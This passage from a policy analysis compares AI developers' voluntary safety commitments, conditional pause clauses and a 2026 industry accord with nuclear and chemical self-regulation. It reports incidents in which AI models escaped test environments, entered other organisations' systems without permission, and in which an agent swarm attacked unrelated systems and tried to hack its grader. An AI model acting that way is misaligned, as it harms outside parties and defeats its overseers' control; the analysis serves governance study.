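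The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party checks at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6 percent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. It gives no figures for comparable firms outside the programme, so readers cannot judge the programme's effect from these numbers.

### Nuclear operators and the Peach Bottom shutdown

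The American nuclear industry built a stronger system. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees therefore called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

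INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities and visit each plant about every two years. The institute grades plants from 1, the best, to 5, and tells the utilities' chief executives how their plants compare. A bad grade can embarrass a chief executive in front of the others and raise the plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. If managers do not respond, INPO can appeal to the company's board of directors. The institute keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plants to be open with inspectors but prevents the public from checking its work.

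The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government regulator that can shut down a reactor, stands behind INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the different penalties worked together. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO concluded in a December 1985 study that the performance of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, was still declining. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors and criticized the operations staff's complacency. On 31 March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, the NRC shut down both reactors. The company could not restart either one until it submitted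 a detailed plan for running the plant safely.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". On 11 January 1988 INPO wrote confidentially to a special committee of Philadelphia Electric's board about serious performance problems at the plant and in the company's management (INPO, 1988). The company's president resigned on 3 February (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). Later that year the head of the NRC's staff proposed action against the company and individual members of the plant's operating shifts (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*).

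INPO's criticism and a fine had not fixed the plant in the 15 months before the shutdown. The reactors had already been idle for nine months when the board committee received INPO's letter. The letter may have helped directors see that the problem reached top management, but the shutdown gave them a much stronger reason to act. Peer pressure alone probably would not have been enough.

Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO's own effect is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox conclude from the contrast with Responsible Care that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's performance and have no stake in the result.

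After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, a US government commission asked whether the oil and gas industry could create a body like INPO to supplement government oversight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission's chapter on the industry, *Safety is not proprietary*, also called for more effective government oversight.

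### Which of these supports AI developers have

Frontier AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' reasons to watch each other, because there are only a few of them and a serious accident at one could bring tighter regulation for all. But they compete much more directly. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without threatening its sales. An AI developer that let a rival's engineer inspect its work could reveal secrets that would help the rival overtake it.

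Independent assessors could avoid that problem. Embedded evaluators, who have ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer, would be the closest equivalent to ditch-riders. But evidence from irrigation and forests suggests that it matters whom they answer to. If the developer can choose them, limit what they see and dismiss them, they are in a weaker position than guards who work for the whole community.

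The assessors would also need specific standards to apply. Responsible Care's auditors could certify a company's procedures without establishing that it polluted less. An AI accord could have the same flaw if it required each developer to have a safety process but let the developer decide what counted as safe enough.

Penalties between a private warning and a complete shutdown are harder to find. Nuclear operators must carry insurance, so their insurer can charge more for a badly run plant. AI developers face no comparable requirement that would give insurers the same influence over them. An accord could create its own intermediate penalties, such as inspecting a member more often, suspending its access to shared research or keeping part of its deposit. These would suit minor breaches, provided members imposed them.

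The largest gap is in regulation. American law does not require an AI developer to hold an operating licence like a nuclear plant's, although the government has other ways to stop a release. Assessors could still take their concerns to a developer's board, as INPO did with Philadelphia Electric. But Philadelphia Electric's plant could not sell electricity until its directors satisfied the NRC, while an AI developer's directors could receive an equally critical letter with their system still earning money.

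## What AI developers have promised, and on what conditions

AI developers made their first major safety promises to a government in 2023, with no licence at stake and no penalty for breaking them. In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

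The companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming. They promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and reward people who report flaws. They said they would keep these promises until laws on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no system for monitoring compliance.

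### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each item its documents showed it had met. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements came from the vague wording of the commitments.

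The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
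| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Half the companies earned their points for marking AI-generated sound and images even though they make no models that produce them. The paper's two average scores for protecting model weights differ because one gives Palantir zero and the other gives it full marks. Scores on individual items varied even more. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

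A company that scored zero may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. A point can also be too generous. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show whether the companies would have done the same without the promises, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, unlike King and Lenox in their study of Responsible Care.

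### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below them. This promise made no exception for what rivals might do. But each company chose its own thresholds, and again there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

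Anyone can check whether a company has published a document on time. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It planned a revised version within three months, missed that date too, and published its finished framework in August 2025. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. Neither company faced any consequence beyond criticism.

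### Promises that depend on rivals

The Carnegie Endowment describes developers' safety frameworks as "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer commits to delaying it until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would first have to ensure that users could not extract that help and that terrorists could not steal the weights. These conditions concern the developer's own model, but some frameworks also contain a condition about rivals, which makes them conditional commitments of the kind Ostrom found among irrigators.

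OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI was still applying the framework containing the clause in September 2026, when it classed its Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk in *Path to Astra*.

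Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, adding a new class of capability levels in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in early December, contains clauses that require stronger safeguards when Anthropic's rivals behave well or are far behind, whereas OpenAI's clause permits weaker safeguards when a rival behaves badly. Anthropic's main clauses apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The last row of the table shows what the other three leave open.

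| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals at this level have demonstrably strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, with delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |
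| A close rival has weak or unknown safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The two approaches give opposite results when a developer cannot tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards because it has not confirmed that anyone has fallen short, while Anthropic has no duty to delay because it lacks strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

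### How Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set safety levels for increasingly capable models. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state.

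The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

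In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and added the clauses about competitors. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

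Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". The 2024 footnote would already have let Anthropic respond if it did, so the 2026 change did more than add flexibility. Anthropic used to have a duty to hold back, from which a rival's misconduct could release it, but now in most cases it has that duty only if its rivals behave well. This is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul, although each company there could set its own thresholds.

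Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it to. In July it narrowed the definition of its research threshold to exclude cases where AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic now promises less about when it will stop, but Version 3.0 and its successors also introduced regular public risk reports and, in some cases, compulsory outside review.

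### Who decides that a rival has fallen short

A developer that invokes a clause about its rivals decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short and how far to respond. Under WTO rules, judges and arbitrators make those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead with a model. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors, must also approve. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop the model. OpenAI's clause leaves OpenAI to confirm that a rival has created new risks.

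Developers have little evidence about their rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. Wang and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 companies they scored had published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights. A competitor reading the same documents could easily conclude that a company was neglecting security when it was only keeping its measures secret.

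Even a developer's own models can be hard to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR, an independent evaluation group with extensive access to non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it. Since a company and a well-informed reviewer can differ by months about the company's own systems, a rival looking from outside will make larger mistakes.

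The clauses also leave the size of the response open. A trade arbitrator starts from the harm a breach has done, whereas OpenAI's limit depends on how careless the other developer is, because OpenAI only has to remain more protective than that developer. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop almost all of its own and still meet this condition. OpenAI must also judge that its response will not meaningfully raise overall risk, but a reckless rival makes that risk so high that any single addition looks small.

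OpenAI's clause also does not require it to restore its safeguards once the rival improves, whereas trade retaliation must end when the violation does. Anthropic's clauses can raise its standards again, but its promise to delay while in the lead expires as soon as a rival catches up, even if the rival caught up by skipping safety work.

### How one misreading lowers two sets of safeguards

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and developers A and B both start at 80. Each has a clause that lets it drop to 2 points above a rival that seems to have fallen behind, and neither has to go back up. A twice underestimates B's safeguards by 20 points.

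| Event | A's safeguards | B's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 |
| A thinks B is at 60 | 62 | 80 |
| B sees that A is at 62 | 62 | 64 |
| A thinks B is at 44 | 46 | 64 |
| B sees that A is at 46 | 46 | 48 |

B made no mistake, since it responded to a real drop. But its response made A's error look almost correct, because A had thought that B was at 60 and B was soon at 64. Overestimates don't reverse the decline, since nothing would oblige A to improve if it thought that B was at 100. The safeguards therefore drift downward even if the developers overestimate each other as often as they underestimate each other.

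An expiry date would not solve the problem. If each adjustment lapsed after six months, A would check again, find B at 64 and be entitled to renew its adjustment. B could do the same after finding A at 62. Both would have to return to 80 together to recover.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's could reverse the slide if both developers adopted it and it applied all the time. Once B had dropped to 64, A would have to rise from 62 to 66, then B to 68, and so on back to 80. This works only if each can see the other's safeguards accurately. If the condition applied only when a developer loosened its safeguards, neither would have to raise them again.

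The danger grows with the number of developers, because a single careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. Suppose every developer checks each of the others twice a year, with a 5 percent chance of a serious underestimate each time. Two developers make four checks a year and can expect one such mistake every five years, while six developers make 60 checks and can expect three mistakes a year. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals becomes harder to trigger as the number of developers grows, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. If each of five rivals independently has an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, all five will do so only about 33 percent of the time.

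### The case for a clause about rivals

Anthropic argues that a developer that stops alone may make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy.

Whether a careful developer should continue alongside a careless rival depends on how much it reduces the rival's risk. Suppose the rival has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the careful developer adds 1 percentage point by continuing. If the careful developer's research and example cut the rival's risk to 8 percent, the total is about 9 percent, so a pause would make things worse. If they cut it only to 9.5 percent, the total is about 10.5 percent, and a pause would be better. Nobody can measure these numbers well. Every developer can regard itself as the careful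 one, and a developer that wants to continue has an obvious reason to choose favourable numbers.

Unlike an unconditional promise, a conditional promise of restraint can also give rivals a reason to restrain themselves. But the threat to withdraw restraint deters a rival only if the rival expects to lose something. A developer that weakens its safeguards may take some of the rival's sales, but the public, not the rival, would bear most of the added danger.

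An honest conditional promise may also last longer than an absolute one that a company would abandon under pressure. Trade agreements have escape clauses for this reason, though a country that uses one normally has to give something up in return. OpenAI would have to acknowledge its adjustment publicly, which could reduce trust in the company, but there is no fixed penalty. The irrigators Ostrom studied also made their restraint conditional, but they could see whether their neighbours were cheating, so they were much less likely to retaliate against someone who had kept the rules.

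In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and that the new monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that used to run the models it covers. Earlier that year, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI showed that a company can do so for a short time. But it had strong reasons of its own, because it needed to secure its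 research systems against the models it was training, and a two-week pause gives rivals much less time to catch up than a year-long one.

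## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord commits all six companies to the same layers of safety controls and audits. Over the previous three months, many of the industry's leaders had asked for something more ambitious, a way for developers to slow down together.

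### The summer's calls for a slower pace

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that developers should start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government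 got involved.

Security incidents made the warning more concrete. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the largest developers met officials at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about the government's rules for frontier models.

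Amodei published a plan for pacing on 12 September and gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training in August. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

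When people first proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. The essay argues that this has changed, and that an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. It proposes three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
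- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but not to a slower pace. Amodei wrote that the limits on speed would need the whole industry's participation, and that some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult.

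*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both responded favourably. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A common limit on speed tends to protect whoever is ahead when it starts. That is a reason to have someone other than the leader set the limit, but it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

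### Four layers of controls

The accord's text fills a single page, followed by a page of signatures. It requires four layers of controls and audits at each company.

| Layer | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and use, and keep models from hacking |
| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
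| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

The internal controls must cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that the companies will carry them out either way.

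The accord contains no penalties, and nobody has the job of deciding whether a company has broken it. It sets no deadlines, only a general duty to resolve issues promptly. It also does not limit how fast companies may develop more capable models, though such a limit was the purpose of Amodei's second step. The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a promise not to develop a model whose risks a company could not keep below its own thresholds, but the accord does not include even that.

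The standard for the audits is also weak. The outside auditor must judge whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Since each company designs its own controls, a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness, and outside certification made no measurable difference to its members' pollution or accidents.

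### A start, or a promise without a penalty

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

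Others defend the accord as sound self-regulation. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards an industry standard, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the layers of auditing would help the public trust the technology. The article also reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

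This defence has some merit. The ozone treaty began with cuts that many producers were already willing to make, and its members tightened it repeatedly. Outside auditors and board committees would be useful to a stricter accord because they could collect the evidence that penalties depend on. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported, in Basu's summary, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee could have helped, because under the accord such warnings should also reach independent directors.

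But the accord sets no consequence if the directors ignore them too. A company that skipped its outside audit would risk only its reputation, and even that risk is small because the companies don't have to publish the results. Its competitors would have no right to see the auditor's report or to complain to anyone about it. In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, a plant owner who ignored the industry's own inspectors still had to deal with a regulator that could shut the reactor down. The ozone treaty banned trade with outsiders from the beginning, so it already had penalties when its members strengthened it.

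Anthropic has taken the clearest action of any signatory since September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised before the accord. Amodei now calls for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards these principles. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

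OpenAI's position has been more mixed. On the day its president signed the accord, the company launched products meant to make AI agents more persistent and independent, while Altman said it would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary of 2 December, counts OpenAI among the companies that want to pace. The accord sets no date for any of its layers, so a signatory that has not yet hired an outside auditor is not late.

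Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's belief that a leading company can pull its rivals up to better safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". A company that stays in the lead also pushes its rivals to develop faster. If even the best company's practices are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains are not worth the added speed.

### Why audits leave the race in place

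The accord has no speed limit, and the economist Li Gan has modeled what that could mean. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three AI labs through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they get through the period safely, they compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

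Slower progress helps because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means the labs spend longer with each generation of risky models. In Gan's main example, the benefit outweighs this drawback.

Let V be the reduction in hazard if all three labs take one month longer. Hazard is risk added up over time, and for small amounts a hazard of 1 percent is about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If only one lab takes the extra month, the hazard falls by just V/3, because the other two continue as before. The lab that waits loses 0.25 percent of its expected value simply from finishing later, and another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. It therefore waits only if

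V / 3 ≥ 0.25 + 2.5

which means that V must be at least 8.25 percent. Under a common rule all three wait together, so nobody falls behind. The full reduction V then only has to exceed the 0.25 percent cost of finishing later. A racing lab's threshold is 33 times as high.

The table shows what the labs do as a result. The takeoff lengths in the last two rows follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

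| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| All follow a rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% |
| Three labs race with more safety research | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |

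The best common rule nearly stops capability research at first, but takeoff takes only about four times as long because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months the labs have about 2,900 times their initial computing power, so even 0.06 percent of it is more than they started with.

When one lab alone adopts this pace, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. A voluntary promise by all three labs to follow the rule would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. At that slow pace, another month of delay removes a hazard of only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.25 percent at which a lab would choose to wait.

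The accord's audits could make the labs do more safety research, but they would not change this incentive. In the last row of the table, every lab devotes 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. But the labs also increase their capability research until no computing power is left for customers, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent. With the same share for safety under a common rule, it would be 4 percent. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of it yielded 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed. But they would respond by racing faster, so it would fall only to 66 percent.

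These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50 percent on capability research. The model therefore shows only how much a lead must be worth to real labs if they race this hard, not whether they do. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab's threshold for waiting is then about 7 times that of the common rule, instead of 33 times.

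The basic conclusion depends less on these inputs. As long as being ahead is valuable, an agreement that lets each lab choose its own speed does not remove the reason to hurry. Two of the model's simplifications matter more. In the model, labs earn nothing from customers during takeoff, so they lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers. Audits also have no effect on speed in the model, although a serious finding could hold up a training run, much as the Hugging Face incident did at OpenAI. Under the accord, however, a finding would slow a developer only if its own managers or directors decided to wait.

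Gan finds that the labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about building more capable models, since none could then get ahead. In practice, labs would be tempted to keep their best findings secret, and whatever they did publish would also help foreign rivals.

### What a trade-style version would add

WTO members know which tariffs they have promised, who decides disputes and how large a penalty can be. The table lists the accord's clauses and omissions, and what a version as specific as the WTO's rules would need.

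| In the accord | In a trade-style version |
|---|---|
| Controls on dangerous capabilities and hacking | A list of required tests, and of events that count as a breach |
| An internal team that ensures the company fixes problems | A deadline for each type of problem, after which it becomes a breach |
| An outside auditor | An auditor the company can't dismiss alone, who reports to all members |
| A committee of the company's own board | A standing panel outside the companies that rules on complaints within days or weeks |
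| Regular meetings about standards | A voting rule, so that no single member can block a new standard |
| Possible laws at some later time | A date or event after which members accept binding law |
| No penalty | A published scale of penalties, and a duty on members to apply them |
| No limit on speed | A limit that inspectors can measure |
| No terms for leaving | A notice period, and a deposit that a departing member forfeits |

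Anthropic has said that for a pause to be credible, each lab must be able to check that the others have stopped, and the agreement must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Lawfare, 2026). The accord sets none of these terms, and competition law may limit how far companies can set them on their own.

The first clause would be the easiest to make specific. "Ensure that models do not hack" could become a duty to report every unauthorized entry into an outside system within, say, three days. Investigators can often confirm an entry from the victim's records, without relying only on the developer's account. A panel would find it much harder to judge compliance with a vaguer duty to monitor alignment, because experts disagree about how to measure alignment.

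A speed limit could cap the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the measure Gan's model uses. Computing use leaves records of what ran on which chips and for how long, but developers could relabel capability research as safety research or customer service. A limit on the size of individual training runs would be easier to check, though developers could get around it by finding more efficient methods. Amodei's November essay proposes a speed limit aimed at full recursive self-improvement, the research that speeds up everything else.

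Gan's model also gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed. Suppose all three labs follow the common rule and one secretly gains a small lead. Each month of lead raises that lab's expected value by 0.25 percent from finishing earlier and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize, less about 0.08 percent for the added hazard. The net gain is about 2.7 percent, or $27 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. To offset it, the penalty has to be at least that large, and twice as large if the other members detect only half of such breaches.

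In a small breach of this kind, the offending lab gains as much as its two rivals lose together, because the common rule already maximizes the three labs' total value. A penalty under the WTO's rule of equivalence would therefore be just large enough to cancel the gain, if detection were certain and payment immediate. It would not account for the added danger to everyone outside the three companies.

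A deposit could cover the penalty for a lead of a few days, but hardly for a lead of a year, which would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. For a lead that long, members would need a penalty that takes away the lead itself, such as making the violator stop capability research until the others catch up. They could also ask Nvidia, a signatory, to stop supplying the violator with chips, though the accord gives Nvidia no such role. A cutoff would hurt Google less than a developer that depends on Nvidia, because Google designs its own chips.

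Liability for damage could add a penalty that doesn't depend on the members' willingness to punish each other. Amodei wants courts to keep holding developers responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with new AI laws. Mowshowitz agrees but argues that liability isn't enough. It usually applies only after someone has been harmed, whereas a speed limit is meant to prevent an accident that no company could pay for.

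### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these penalties depend on someone finding the breach. In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators, such as a team from METR, would do this. They would check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The accord requires less, since its outside auditor must assess the controls but has no guaranteed access to staff, training runs or records between assessments.

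Continuous access matters because an undetected lead grows over time. Suppose three labs follow Gan's common rule, but one secretly returns to spending 50 percent of its computing power on capability research at the start of the takeoff period. Gan's equations imply the following results if the others stop it after one month or after twelve.

| Time before discovery | Lead at the end of takeoff | Chance of winning the prize |
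|---|---|---|
| No breach | None | 33% |
| 1 month | About 2 weeks | 34% |
| 12 months | About 13 months | 56% |

An annual audit could miss the breach for up to a year. Evaluators who see the company's computing records every week should notice it much sooner, while the advantage it brings is still small enough for a realistic penalty to outweigh. They can also prevent mistaken retaliation, because a developer that can trust an evaluator's report on its rival doesn't have to guess about the rival's safeguards.

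That only works if the rival's evaluators are allowed to share what they find, and a full report could reveal trade secrets. The evaluators could give the other members short answers to agreed questions, such as whether the company stayed within its limit on training, and give the details only to the panel that rules on disputes. Developers would still have to trust that the evaluators had looked in the right places, since a company could run work on rented computers that its evaluators never see.

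The comparison with banks also leaves out that a bank supervisor works for a government agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business. The bank can't send the supervisor away, but Anthropic invited its evaluators and could send them away unless a contract or a law guarantees their access. An accord could make evaluators as independent as Valencia's ditch-riders if all members paid them from a common fund and only the members together could remove them. It could also treat a refusal of access as a breach in itself, because a panel can establish that a developer locked its evaluators out much more easily than it can find out what the developer was hiding.

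## An accord with penalties among developers: coordinated pausing and competition law

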